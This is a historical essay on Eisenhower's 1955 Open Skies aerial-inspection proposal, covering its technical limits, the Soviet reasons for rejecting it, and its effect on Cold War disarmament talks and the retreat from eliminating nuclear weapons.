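At the smallest scale, a large bomber is a recognisable speck and a fuel truck is barely a dot. At 1:10,000 an interpreter can count the trucks, but photographing the whole country would take more than nine times as much flying. Inspectors would therefore have to search the small-scale pictures first, then take close-ups of places that looked interesting. The blueprints would help show them where to start.

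Enlarging the small-scale pictures would not solve the problem, because an enlargement cannot show anything that the lens and film did not record. Whitmore ridiculed a television programme that had shown a photograph of all Manhattan and then, after several enlargements, three people drinking tea on a patio. He was equally scornful of a claim that one aircraft could photograph a strip 490 miles wide and reveal the capacity of oil refineries, some of them 245 miles from the camera. Camouflage, forests and underground buildings were harder problems, for which he suggested only research on infra-red and colour film.

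### A bomber force and a hidden stock of bombs

Suppose the Soviet Union decides to attack the United States with 100 bombers, many of which must refuel at airfields near the Arctic coast. Fuel and ground crews go north first. Two days before the attack, the bombers leave their usual bases and gather at the northern airfields. In the last six hours, crews load the bombs and fill the tanks.

Massed aircraft would be the easiest warning sign to spot. Photo interpreters could count the bombers at each airfield and compare the number with the blueprint. If they found twenty at an airfield where the Soviet government had listed none, and empty parking places at the usual bases, they would have good reason for alarm.

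The length of the warning would depend on how often aircraft photographed the airfields. If an aircraft photographed each northern airfield once a day, the bombers would have been there for 12 hours on average before it passed. If the film then took another 12 hours to bring back, develop and study, the United States would learn of the bombers 24 hours before they took off on average, or 12 hours in the worst case. Either warning would be long enough to move many American bombers away from their crowded bases.

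Bad weather would greatly reduce the chance of discovering the bombers before take-off. When the Joint Chiefs later set conditions for a test area, they asked for weather that would allow daylight photography at least 25 per cent of the time. If aircraft can photograph the northern airfields only once in four days, the chance falls to about three in eight. In midwinter, airfields that far north have little or no daylight.

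Fuelling is a more definite sign of attack than massing, but photographs of it would usually arrive too late. Even one taken six hours before take-off would not reach the interpreters until six hours after it. An observer at the airfield with a radio could report the fuel trucks within minutes, which is a good reason to have ground observers as well as aerial photography.

Dispersal is harder to interpret. The photographs would look the same whether a government had spread its bombers over many airfields to prepare an attack or because it feared one and did not want to lose them all at once.

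An attacker who knew the flight schedule could also avoid massing its forces by sending a smaller force from its usual bases. Such a force might destroy several cities, but it would have little chance of destroying enough American bombers to escape retaliation. The inspection system was therefore most useful against the large first strike that governments feared most. Whitmore also argued that the amount of deception needed to hide preparations for such a strike would deter an attacker. He added that the task of detection would change as the capability to launch one grew.

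Suppose that the same government leaves 100 nuclear bombs off its lists and keeps them in an ordinary warehouse. An aerial photograph would show only the roof. The bombs need no runway and might not move for years, so more frequent flights or sharper film would not help. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, similarly noted in 1957 that nuclear work could go on in buildings with no distinctive shape. The Soviet Union could provide accurate lists of its forces and bases, pass every check in the American plan, and still have a secret stock of bombs. Eisenhower had admitted this in his speech, and the plan was not meant to solve the problem.

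### The danger from the inspection aircraft

Senator Knowland had feared that Soviet inspection aircraft would carry nuclear bombs, and Dulles had answered that there need not be many of them.

Dulles was right about simple mapping. At Whitmore's rate, ten aircraft could photograph the 48 states, about 3 million square miles, in six clear days. Watching airfields every day would take more aircraft. The force that the Joint Chiefs proposed in October would have had more than 200, assuming 45 to an Air Force wing and 12 to a Navy squadron. But that force was for the much larger Soviet Union, and its aircraft would not all have flown at once.

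But a small number was little comfort when one hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. Searching each aircraft before it entered and keeping an American on board offered better protection. The Harvard Crimson wrote that the host country would need counter-inspectors for the searches and that some dread would remain even then. The outline plan provided for the American on board but left the procedure for clearing aircraft to later negotiations.

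## Why did the Soviet Union reject the plan as espionage?

The Soviet government rejected the plan before anyone discussed such details. Khrushchev refused it privately on the evening of 21 July, but the government took another five months to complete its public refusal, which began politely. Soviet leaders objected that the flights would gather intelligence, that the plan cut no weapons, that it left out American bases abroad, and that both countries were too large to search. Espionage is the best known of these objections, although Bulganin did not raise it in his long letter to Eisenhower of 19 September.

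### From Bulganin's courtesy to Khrushchev's attack

According to Eisenhower's 1963 memoir, which Boulden quotes, Bulganin said that the offer seemed to have real merit and that the Soviet Union would study it at once. At the buffet that followed, Eisenhower explained the offer again to Khrushchev and Molotov at six o'clock, about an hour and a half after he had made it.

Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, recorded this talk in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), where he called the Soviet reaction "100 percent negative". Khrushchev argued that the plan would help neither disarmament nor security, and would only let the two intelligence services confirm the scraps of information they already had. He said that reducing armaments was the way to lower tension, but this plan would leave them as they were and might even let them grow.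 He was polite throughout, however, and said he was convinced that the President was sincere.

Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister and a wartime comrade of Eisenhower's, joined the group and agreed with Khrushchev "as a military man". Eisenhower told him that during the war he would surely have given a great many roubles for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower said that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides. His example is unlikely to have helped, since it reminded two men who feared an attack how useful such photographs would be to an attacker.

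CNA describes Zhukov as reversing himself. At lunch the day before, Eisenhower had told him that no inspector could find 500 hidden atomic bombs, but that nobody could hide airfields, long-range bombers or missile factories. He asked whether inspecting such things was politically possible in the Soviet Union, and Zhukov said it was. Eisenhower had not mentioned inspection from the air, and CNA suspects that he was manoeuvring the Soviets into rejecting something they had seemed to favour. If so, the manoeuvre proved little, because Zhukov could agree in principle to inspectors at an airfield and still object to American planes over the whole country.

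Eisenhower gave two accounts of Khrushchev's objection. According to the State Department minutes, he told the National Security Council on 28 July that Khrushchev had called the plan impractical and mainly propaganda. He said that the next day Khrushchev remarked to a group that some people at conferences made proposals only because they knew others would turn them down. Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev answered that he had not meant the President. The minutes do not mention espionage, but in his 1963 memoir Eisenhower wrote that Khrushchev said the idea was "nothing more than a bald espionage plot against the USSR".

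Bohlen's account of the buffet conversation is the safest to rely on because he was there and wrote it down almost at once. Eisenhower's 1963 memoir came after Soviet missiles had shot down a U-2 and the two governments had quarrelled publicly over spying, which may have affected his memory. The memoir also covers Khrushchev's remarks up to the close of the conference on 23 July, so the phrase may come from a later conversation. The accounts agree that Khrushchev objected to intelligence gathering but differ on whether he accused Eisenhower of a plot. He probably did not do so at the buffet, since he had just praised the President's sincerity.

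On 4 August, Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that aerial photography could not give the expected results, because both countries covered vast territories "in which, if desired, one can conceal anything". (Boulden gives 5 August, the date of the newspaper she cites.) CNA treats this speech as the official rejection, but Bulganin was still discussing the plan with Eisenhower six weeks later.

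Bulganin's letter of 19 September filled much of the front page of Zaria Vostoka (1955), a Communist Party newspaper in Soviet Georgia. He did not doubt that Eisenhower wanted to assure each country that the other would not attack it. He accepted an exchange of military information in principle, provided that all states took part, reported to an international control body, and included their nuclear weapons. He was less willing to accept the flights. He also complained that Stassen, the American delegate in the Disarmament Subcommittee, would discuss little except the Eisenhower plan. According to Bulganin, Stassen would not say whether the United States still stood by the force levels and other terms on which the two sides had nearly agreed.

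The Soviet tone hardened in the autumn. On 10 November, at a conference of foreign ministers in Geneva, Molotov said that the Soviet Union would consider aerial photography as a form of control, but only in the final stage of disarmament. In December the General Assembly voted 56 to 7, with the Soviet bloc opposed, to urge the Subcommittee to give priority to measures such as Open Skies. At the end of the month Khrushchev attacked the United States in a speech and rejected the plan. Boulden suggests that he may have been responding to the vote. A week later he boasted to the leaders of allied Communist parties that the Soviets had smacked the imperialists in the mouth at the recent session of the Supreme Soviet, according to a record in *Chruschtschows Westpolitik 1955 bis 1964* (Wettig, 2016), a German edition of documents from Russian archives.

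### Would the flights have served intelligence?

The flights would have gathered intelligence, mostly for the United States, which had much more to learn. Khrushchev understated his case at the buffet by speaking as though both sides would gain equally. Until then, CNA notes, American aircraft could only fly along the Soviet border, listening to radio signals and taking photographs at an angle.

At breakfast with the British on 20 July, Eisenhower said that the Russians already knew where the American installations were, so he did not feel that the United States would lose anything. According to CNA, the American military would have used what it learned from Open Skies to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

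William Foster, who had led the American delegation to the 1958 talks on surprise attack, told Dulles in January 1959 that Soviet secrecy was more than a "psychopathic attitude toward the outside world". He said it was a valuable military asset, and that keeping missile bases secret was equivalent to hardening them, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*. Hardening a base means protecting it with concrete and earth so that only a very close hit will destroy it.

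An invented example shows how much secrecy can protect a country's bases. Suppose a country has 50 bomber bases, its enemy can aim 100 bombs at them, and each bomb has an even chance of destroying its target. If the enemy knows where all the bases are, it can aim two bombs at each, and 12 or 13 will survive on average. If it knows the locations of only 25, it can aim four bombs at each and destroy nearly all of them, but the other 25 will survive, leaving about 27 in total. To save as many by hardening all 50 bases when the enemy knows every location, the country would have to cut each bomb's chance of success from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent.

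Foster was talking about missiles, which were easier to hide than the Soviet bombers of 1955. Still, the Americans did not know where all the runways were, and a few weeks of photography could have shown them.

The United States replied that both sides would be safer if each could see that the other was not preparing to attack. This answered the charge that the plan was useful only for intelligence, but not the Soviet worry about targets. A photograph that reassured the United States by showing an empty runway would also show where the runway was. The Soviet Union would have had to trust the United States not to use the pictures, and if it could trust its rival that far, it would have had less need of inspection.

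### A plan without arms reductions

Khrushchev complained, correctly, that the plan would not reduce armaments. Bulganin expanded on this in September, asking how flights that would not stop the arms race could remove the danger of war or reduce the cost of weapons. He also feared that inspection without disarmament would make people less vigilant while the danger remained.

Eisenhower answered most fully in a second *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U. S. S. R* (1956), dated 1 March. He was confident that flights and ground inspection together would lead to a reduction of armaments. If the system worked, the United States would help arrange for new nuclear material everywhere to be used for purposes other than weapons. But he also wrote that it might be difficult to agree on reducing the general level of armed forces "at this time". The Soviet Union had accepted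 the Western force ceilings ten months earlier, so Bulganin could fairly read this as confirming his suspicion that the United States wanted inspection now but would make reductions only later, if at all.

Canada, the first country to endorse the plan officially, defended it more modestly. Its delegate Paul Martin conceded that nobody could guarantee later reductions, but said that "a partial answer is better than no answer at all". This is a reasonable reply if both sides have to give up about the same amount, but the Soviet Union would have had to give up more secrecy, and to do so first.

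The two governments were essentially repeating their 1946 quarrel over whether control or disarmament should come first. Molotov's offer in November reversed Eisenhower's order by putting inspection flights after disarmament. Principle could explain this, but the new order also suited a government with weak forces, because once both countries had cut down to equal levels, photographs could no longer show that one of them was far behind.

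A later American proposal helps distinguish between the two explanations. In 1956 the United States suggested a trial inspection of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles in each country, in an area with no sensitive installations. The trial would have exposed very little, but the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, objected strongly because he said the Americans had separated control from any practical measure of disarmament. Fear of exposure cannot easily explain his objection to the trial itself. It may explain a worry about what would follow, because the Soviet government would have found it awkward to refuse the full plan after a successful trial.

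### American bases abroad

Bulganin's letter listed the places outside the United States where American forces were stationed, including Britain, West Germany, Spain, North Africa, Turkey, Japan and the Philippines. Other countries' armies also served with American forces under a single command. The Soviet Union had allies too, he wrote, and a plan limited to American and Soviet territory would not cover any of these forces. He then asked whether the governments concerned would let foreign aircraft photograph their land.

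The plan did leave out forces stationed abroad, and the Americans did more to meet this objection than any other. In October they proposed extending inspection to other countries, and the following March Eisenhower wrote that he would expect it to cover "forces and facilities which we both have outside our borders", if the host countries agreed.

The Soviet government did not accept the extension. It had some excuse, because the Americans could not promise that a dozen other governments would consent, and a single refusal might have kept an important base out of the system. But it did not try to find out which governments would agree. Bulganin raised the bases two months after Khrushchev had rejected the plan, and Moscow still refused after the Americans conceded the point. The objection about the bases was probably sound, but it was probably not why Moscow rejected the plan.

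### Territories too vast to search

Bulganin's statement that a country could hide anything in so much territory seems to contradict Khrushchev's claim that the plan was espionage, because American aircraft that could find nothing important would be of little use for spying.

The two objections are compatible up to a point, because the same photographs could be good enough to help an attacker choose targets but too incomplete to reassure an inspector. An attacker can use a picture of one bomber base even if he hasn't found ten others, while an inspector who wants to rule out an attack has to find nearly all of them.

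Bulganin's argument was correct about bombs, as Eisenhower had told Zhukov over lunch, but much weaker about bombers. Mapping aircraft could photograph the country quickly enough that it would be difficult to keep a bomber force large enough for a surprise attack out of every picture. The argument was also a stronger objection to the Soviet government's own plan. In September, Bulganin was recommending observers at railway junctions to Eisenhower as a guarantee against surprise attack, though each observer could see only the junction where he was posted.

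### Eisenhower's offer to accept both plans

The Americans' best answer to all of this was to combine the two plans. By his own account, Eisenhower offered this at the buffet, when Khrushchev asked him to accept the Soviet plan of 10 May. Khrushchev made no reply and "ran out". Bohlen's memorandum does not mention this exchange. But Eisenhower repeated the offer on 11 October, while recovering in Denver from a heart attack, in his first *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1955). He wrote that the aerial plan was "not a cure-all" and that if Bulganin thought inspection teams at key points would help, "we could accept that too".

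There was a good military case for having both control posts and aerial inspection, because posts would give warning of an army and aircraft might give warning of an air force. Khrushchev had told Eisenhower that the posts were meant to reveal any forward movement of forces, and Eisenhower concluded that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare. Bulganin's letter supports that conclusion, since in it he reminded Eisenhower, as a soldier, that modern war required armies of many millions and enormous quantities of equipment, which would have to pass through ports, junctions and airfields. The Soviet leaders were guarding against another invasion like Germany's in 1941, while the Americans were thinking mainly of bombers.

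The offer was less generous to Moscow than it sounded, though. The Soviet Union had proposed the inspection posts as part of a programme that would also cut armies and ban nuclear weapons, but Eisenhower accepted only the posts, which he had told Khrushchev were impractical. Above all, the Soviet government already thought his plan too intrusive, and the posts would add more inspectors.

### What Soviet sources say about the decision

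Historians still lack most of the Soviet records that could establish the Kremlin's motives. Wettig notes that the minutes of Khrushchev's talks with the American government remain largely closed. The records he could publish show that Khrushchev told many other visitors that showing each other weapons was useless and that security would come from giving them up. Khrushchev argued that inspection made sense only alongside disarmament. Without disarmament it was, in Wettig's summary of the Soviet case, legalised espionage. Wettig does not take the demand for disarmament entirely at face value. The proposal of 10 May would have removed American forces from Europe, and he thinks Khrushchev also meant it to break up NATO.

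Later accounts point to a motive that Soviet leaders could not admit in public, the fear of exposing their country's weakness. In *Peter Jones's "Open Skies"*, a short note on his history of the idea, Jones (2014) writes that Americans took the refusal as a sign of evil intentions, but that this fear was largely behind it. Khrushchev's son Sergei agrees. In *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, he writes that "the Soviets' secret was that they had nothing to hide", and that his father feared the West might be tempted to strike if it learned how weak they were.

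Sergei Khrushchev also remembers a yellow brochure advertising Open Skies. Its photographs, which the brochure said were taken from six miles up, showed first a city, then houses, then cars, and finally a man reading a newspaper in his courtyard. They convinced his father that American aircraft must never fly over the Soviet Union. If he remembers correctly, American publicity helped to defeat the plan by using the sort of trick enlargement that Whitmore ridiculed. Sergei may have the occasion wrong. He says Eisenhower gave his father the brochure in Geneva, but the Americans had kept the offer secret until the last moment and probably would not have had a printed advertisement ready.

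Khrushchev's own words from the time support his son's recollection of his reasons, which would be weak evidence by itself. In his speech to the allied party leaders on 6 January 1956, Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union had enough good aircraft for fighting at short range and was taking steps to develop its air force for war over great distances. In other words, he was satisfied with the aircraft that could reach Western Europe but not yet with those that could reach the United States. He also said that the nuclear weapon works on the mind and sobers the imperialists. Open Skies would have let the United States count Soviet forces, which would have lost some of their value as a deterrent if they depended on the impression they made.

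Khrushchev soon came to rely on such impressions. His aide Oleg Troyanovsky said in an interview published by the National Security Archive, an American research institute, that bluffing was part of Khrushchev's strategy. In Britain in April 1956, for example, Khrushchev falsely claimed that Soviet missiles could hit any spot in the world. When the U-2 flights began that summer, he was reluctant to protest because doing so would reveal that Soviet forces could not shoot the aircraft down. The bluffs came too late to explain his answer at the buffet, but they gave him another reason not to reconsider it.

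The Soviet Union therefore probably refused the flights mainly because it was weak. This fits the speed of Khrushchev's answer and explains why American concessions on bases and control posts made no difference. Weakness was not the only reason, since even a stronger Soviet Union would have had bases to protect. Foster found the Soviet delegates of 1958 self-confident, even arrogant, about their missiles, yet they valued secrecy as much as ever.

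## Did Open Skies turn the talks away from eliminating nuclear weapons?

American delegates gave Open Skies priority for the rest of 1955, even though the Soviets had refused it. They also stopped supporting the terms they had backed in the spring, which would have ended with the elimination of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's plan may have caused this change. It may instead have reflected a change of mind in Washington before the summit, or American officials may have used it to hide a retreat they did not want to announce. The order of events can largely settle whether the plan was the cause. Minutes survive from several secret meetings, and what officials told each other in private can help show whether they also used the plan to hide a retreat.

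### What Washington had decided before the summit

On 4 January 1955 Dulles met Defense Secretary Wilson, Lewis Strauss of the American Atomic Energy Commission and their advisers to review disarmament policy. General Loper of the Defense Department said that no plan could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons, because nobody could fully account for past production. He argued that the United States would endanger the free nations if it kept saying it wanted to eliminate them. He mentioned a suggestion that the United States might support reducing their number instead.

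His department went further and held that no form of disarmament would serve American security for the foreseeable future. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955), one official asked whether the committee supported the idea in Loper's paper of making the detailed plan as unacceptable as possible to the Soviet Union. Wilson rejected this idea and said he wanted a plan fair to both sides. Dulles doubted that any plan would work with a powerful rival whom the United States did not trust. But he said the committee could not call the problem insoluble, because the world would conclude that the Americans wanted to keep their nuclear superiority.

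Eisenhower had been more willing than his military advisers to give up the bomb. He believed that American industry, if safe from nuclear attack, would deter a general war and help to win one. On 10 February he told the National Security Council that he would accept a foolproof system for abolishing nuclear weapons "right this minute", but was now convinced that nobody could devise one. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) is good evidence that the difficulty of inspection changed his mind, since he thought abolition would have been good for the United States.

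At the same meeting the Council recommended that Eisenhower appoint someone to review the whole policy, a job that went to Stassen in March. The existing American positions were therefore already provisional. Delegates would keep supporting them at the United Nations until the review was finished, while avoiding anything that might get in the way of later proposals.

The public talks did not show this. On 8 March, less than four weeks later, the United States joined Britain, France and Canada in submitting a plan that ended with the complete prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons. The Western governments wanted the prohibition and elimination to happen once states had made all their conventional cuts, while the Soviet government wanted them once states had made half. On 19 April Britain and France offered 75 per cent as a compromise. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*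 (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) reports that the United States and Canada withheld approval pending a Soviet answer.

Stassen presented his first report to the Council on 26 May. He recommended that the United States "no longer propose the elimination of nuclear weapons" and asked whether it should concentrate on the aircraft and missiles that would deliver them, to remove the possibility of surprise attack. His plan had two parts:

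- Both sides would stop the further development of their means of delivery. If neither could improve its bombers, submarines and missiles, neither could greatly increase the damage it was able to do.
- Both sides would announce flights, troop movements and submarine activity in advance. If inspectors then found a movement that nobody had announced, they would have a strong sign of hostile intent.

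The United States would keep its large nuclear force throughout the first phase, which might last five or ten years. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that Eisenhower agreed a ban on nuclear weapons had little chance of removing the nuclear danger, and asked for more attention to controls on delivery. According to a chronology at the Eisenhower Library, Stassen's report already included aerial inspection.

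This was two weeks before the Quantico panel finished its report and eight weeks before Eisenhower spoke at Geneva. The rest of the government then argued over Stassen's ideas. The State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy* lists two memoranda from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, one from Wilson to the President and two by Dulles, all from June. On 30 June the National Security Council decided that the United States should "actively seek" international arrangements to regulate and reduce armies and weapons. A later report by Stassen, circulated with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1957), quotes this decision. The decision kept reductions as an aim but did not commit the government to eliminating anything.

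Open Skies therefore cannot have caused the American government to give up on eliminating nuclear weapons. The plan did reflect part of the new policy. Stassen had combined warning of an attack with a limit on the means of delivery, but Eisenhower offered only the warning.

### The directive and the September reservation

At the end of the summit, the four leaders issued a directive to their foreign ministers. Dulles told the National Security Council on 28 July that the American delegation had kept the Soviet proposal to ban the bomb out of the directive "without public notice". Eisenhower had hoped to instruct the United Nations to concentrate on inspection, but State Department minutes show that he gave this up so that the Soviet Union would accept wording that linked German reunification to European security.

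In the final directive, the leaders favoured neither side's order of business. They agreed to work towards a system of disarmament through the Disarmament Subcommittee and to take account of what they had said at Geneva. The Americans still needed to persuade other governments to take up inspection first.

Nobody at the summit had really negotiated about disarmament. As Clemens and Griffiths point out, the Western leaders did not mention the positions their own delegates had defended in the spring. Bulganin had brought a revised version of the 10 May proposal, without some of the terms the West disliked most, including the two-year timetable and the closing of foreign bases. The new version also left out the admission that a state could make nuclear weapons in secret, and it limited the forces of smaller countries to between 150,000 and 200,000 men, at a time when West Germany was planning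 an army of 500,000. The Western leaders replied only that fixed control posts could not guard against surprise attack.

On 25 August, Stassen told the Soviet embassy that when the Subcommittee met again, the United States would consider its earlier positions "reserved and inactive" (State Department, *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955*, 1955). It would neither withdraw nor reaffirm them, because many needed new study in light of the inspection programme and changing technology. Four days later, Eisenhower publicly welcomed the Subcommittee's meeting as a renewal of talks on the limitation of armaments (Eisenhower, *Statement by the President Concerning New York Meeting*, 1955). Stassen announced the reservation to the Subcommittee on 6 September.

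In practice, the United States was no longer offering its terms from the spring, so the Soviet delegates could not accept them. The reservation covered nuclear weapons, cuts in conventional forces, and the order of the stages. It was the clearest break in the talks, and Stassen justified it partly by saying that inspection, the subject of Eisenhower's new plan, needed study.

### Was the plan a cover?

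On 13 October the National Security Council discussed what Dulles should take to the coming conference of foreign ministers. Vice President Richard Nixon presided because Eisenhower was ill. Britain had suggested that an international group of scientists look for ways to detect past and present production of nuclear material. Strauss wanted the British to call this off, because the United States could not share some of its secret information with such a group.

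Dulles saw a different danger, that scientists might find a sure method of detection. He said the American government had for some years given the lack of one as its chief reason for refusing to reduce or ban nuclear weapons, and that if the scientists found one, "the entire U.S. position would be exposed". Yet he did not feel able to tell the world that nuclear weapons were here to stay. Stassen also opposed saying so in public, and thought the government was gradually persuading people that nobody could ban the bomb. Admiral Radford said that American security would depend on these weapons indefinitely. The minutes of the National Security Council (1955) are the strongest evidence that American officials were hiding a retreat from the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons.

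They hid it mainly behind the problem of detection, but that problem was real. Strauss reminded the Council that American scientists had found no way to detect past production. Eisenhower had given the same reason in private in February, when he had nothing to gain by inventing it. Radford, by contrast, would have wanted to keep the weapons even if inspectors could have found every one.

Open Skies also helped these officials by giving American delegates something hopeful to propose while they avoided the question of a ban. Dulles told the Council that Eisenhower had offered the plan less as a technical scheme than as a way to change the atmosphere of the world. He also thought it had put the Russians "on the hook", because they found it awkward either to accept or to refuse, and he did not want to make their position easier by offering a smaller trial. Dulles was describing how he wanted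 to use the plan in October, and Eisenhower may have intended something different in July.

After the foreign ministers failed to agree in November, Pravda, the Communist Party's newspaper, accused the Americans of discussing only Eisenhower's plan and "divorcing this issue from the pressing task of ending the arms race". Dulles dismissed the Soviet proposals for a nuclear ban and troop withdrawals as "paper pledges". The Harvard Crimson's *Disarming Proposal* (1955) judged both criticisms correct, since neither government had offered a practical programme of disarmament.

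### The General Assembly's new order of priorities

The United States next tried to persuade the wider United Nations to put inspection first. With Britain, France and Canada, it drafted the text that became General Assembly resolution 914 (X). The four sponsors asked governments to keep seeking a comprehensive disarmament plan but to give priority to confidence-building measures, such as Open Skies and the Soviet control posts, and to any part of a disarmament plan that was already feasible and had adequate safeguards.

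The United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (1955) records the bargaining over disputed parts of the text. India proposed that governments take these measures "as initial steps" and give both kinds equal priority. The sponsors accepted the phrase but left out "equal". They also agreed to refer to the Assembly's 1954 resolution, which had set the total prohibition of nuclear weapons as a goal. They asked each state to continue its own research on detection methods and to consult the others, which was close to what Strauss had wanted in October.

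The Soviet delegation left Open Skies in the resolution but proposed giving equal priority to the Soviet plans for arms reductions and a nuclear ban. The committee rejected this by 39 votes to 6, with 12 abstentions. Nobody voted against the paragraph on a comprehensive plan. So the governments still agreed on the long-term goal, but the Soviet bloc lost the argument over what to do first. On 16 December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 56 votes to 7.

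Lodge, who had managed the American campaign, told Stassen that the sponsors had won the vote partly by adding harmless verbiage from other countries' proposals. Eisenhower had also let them link Open Skies to some limited disarmament, which answered the Soviet charge that the United States cared only about inspection.

In the same letter Lodge asked Stassen to lift the reservation, which he called clumsy and damaging. He added that the United States could "get the same results" without it, so he was asking for a change of method more than of policy. He also warned that other governments would soon demand to know whether the United States favoured a nuclear ban "even as an ultimate objective". Stassen's latest policy paper did not seem to answer this and was unclear about reducing stockpiles.

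The table compares the Western position in the spring with American priorities at the end of the year.

| | Western position, March to May 1955 | American priorities, September to December 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Cut armies to agreed ceilings and eliminate nuclear weapons | Guard against surprise attack and build confidence, with comprehensive disarmament as a later goal |
| Object inspected | Whatever installations inspectors needed to see, first for conventional cuts and then for nuclear disarmament | Forces, bases and transport centres, from the air and from ground posts |
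| Order of steps | Conventional cuts in two stages, then nuclear elimination, with inspectors in place before each stage | Inspection first, together with any disarmament measures already feasible |
| Nuclear stocks | Complete elimination at the end | No clear American position on elimination, and more research on detection |

### What stayed on the agenda

The change looks smaller than it does in the table when events after December 1955 are included. Even while the reservation was in force, Dulles told the foreign ministers on 11 November that the United States would restrict nuclear tests if governments could agree to "eliminate or limit" nuclear weapons under proper safeguards, according to the Eisenhower Library's chronology. The following March, Eisenhower offered to stop adding new material to weapon stockpiles. On 3 April 1956, the American delegation proposed a first phase of disarmament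 that combined Open Skies with limits on conventional arms and nuclear tests, according to another part of the chronology. This brought force limits back into the talks about seven months after American delegates had reserved them.

The four Western members of the Subcommittee made a much more detailed offer on 29 August 1957. The United States and the Soviet Union would each cut its armed forces to 2.5 million men within a year. If inspectors confirmed this and political disputes eased, the two countries could negotiate further cuts to 2.1 million and then 1.7 million. The last figure was still higher than the 1 to 1.5 million that the West had proposed in 1955.

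The 1957 offer also included limits on nuclear weapons. Once inspectors were ready, all new fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, would go to peaceful uses or supervised storage. The nuclear powers would then transfer some of their older material, in instalments and fixed proportions. They would suspend tests for one year, possibly two, and promise to use nuclear weapons only in self-defence against armed attack.

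These terms avoided the worst of the stockpile problem, because each side would keep an arsenal and inspectors would not have to reconstruct past production. But the offer set no date for any country to give up its last nuclear weapons.

The package included inspection against surprise attack, and its sponsors insisted that the parts were inseparable. The American ambassador in Moscow wrote that it favored the West so heavily that the United States should not expect the Soviet Union to accept it, or treat a refusal as a fair test of Soviet intentions. Stassen cited this view in the report that Lay circulated, which recommended separating the parts. The package is good evidence that American policy still included real limits, but weaker evidence that the government expected an agreement on them.

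The Soviet government was also moving towards partial steps. Clemens and Griffiths trace its interest in them to the test ban and control posts in its proposal of 10 May 1955, ten weeks before Eisenhower's speech. In February 1956 Khrushchev said he was willing to begin with steps such as ending hydrogen bomb tests. Boulden reports that on 27 March his delegation proposed reducing conventional arms without any link to nuclear reductions. A year earlier, the Soviet Union had demanded an immediate nuclear ban.

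Open Skies did not permanently end discussion of eliminating nuclear weapons, whatever its effect on the agenda in 1955. Soviet disarmament programmes never dropped the goal, and in September 1959 Khrushchev brought comprehensive disarmament back to the centre of the talks with a speech at the United Nations. Ten countries met to discuss it in 1960, and by September 1961 the Soviet and Western governments had moved closer to agreement in principle.

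### Washington, Moscow or the stockpiles?

Evangelista puts most of the responsibility on Washington, arguing that it did not want an agreement in 1955. The secret minutes support this claim about the Defense Department and Radford. *The Illusion of Progress, 1956*, a chapter on Stassen's work that year, shows that the resistance continued. It reports that Stassen called his January 1956 proposals a compromise, but Dulles and the Joint Chiefs complained that they could find no evidence of one. Soviet historians complained more specifically that the United States had not supported the British and French compromise of April 1955.

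The American reservation on force levels is the best evidence for Evangelista's argument. Inspectors could count soldiers without knowing how much plutonium a country had made, so the stockpile problem did not require the reservation. The American government could partly answer that the Western plan was a single sequence, so if the last step was impossible, the earlier steps had to be reconsidered. But that was a reason to revise the sequence in negotiation rather than reserve a position on force levels, and the Soviet Union had just accepted the Western ceilings. Hansard (1955) records British ministers telling Parliament in December 1955 that the Soviet proposals still contained the same figures.

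Other historians are more skeptical of the Soviet concessions. Wettig thinks Khrushchev meant the May proposal partly to break up NATO. If so, the United States may have given up less than Evangelista believes. Soviet policy had also been inconsistent in the months before the proposal. In 1956 a British delegate denied that the West had retreated and accused the Soviet Union of abandoning earlier positions on two issues (United Nations, 1956). This record gives reasons for American caution, but any Soviet retreats in 1956 came too late to explain a change Washington had made the year before.

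Boulden traces the shift to the difficulty of verifying nuclear limits, and adds that it left the Western governments without a coherent position, which the Soviet Union exploited. The verification problem explains why the talks moved away from elimination better than bad faith on either side does. It accounts for Eisenhower's change of mind in February and the Soviet admission in May, and helps explain why negotiators kept returning to test bans and controls on new production, which did not depend on finding every existing bomb.

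The stockpile problem was therefore probably the main reason the United States gave up elimination as a practical aim between January and May 1955. Many American officials accepted this readily because they wanted to keep the weapons anyway. Open Skies came later and affected the public talks from September. It made inspection without arms limits the leading American proposal and helped officials avoid saying what had happened to the earlier proposals. Even without Open Skies, Stassen would probably have placed a reservation on the old positions that autumn, since the Council had agreed in February to keep them only until it had reviewed them.

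## What happened when surprise attack was negotiated on its own?

After 1955 the Americans looked for an area small or empty enough that the Soviet Union would let them inspect it. They proposed a test area in 1956, zones in Europe and the Far East in 1957, and the Arctic in 1958. The 1957 zones were still part of a wider disarmament offer, but in 1958 the two sides took up surprise attack as a separate issue, first in the United Nations Security Council and then at a conference of experts in Geneva. The experts never agreed on an agenda, and some of the Americans came home thinking that inspection alone could make their country less safe.

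### From a test area to zones

The Americans intended the test area as a rehearsal. Each country would set aside 20,000 to 30,000 square miles, an area no bigger than Scotland. Even 30,000 square miles was only about 1 per cent of the 48 states and less than half of 1 per cent of the Soviet Union. According to Boulden, each country would keep a naval installation, an air force unit and an army combat unit there for the other side to inspect. Inspectors could have learned how quickly film reached an interpreter or whether an observer could get a message out, but almost nothing about whether either country was preparing an attack. Gromyko turned the test down, but Canadian officials began privately asking the Americans and the British whether the Canadian Arctic might be useful for something similar.

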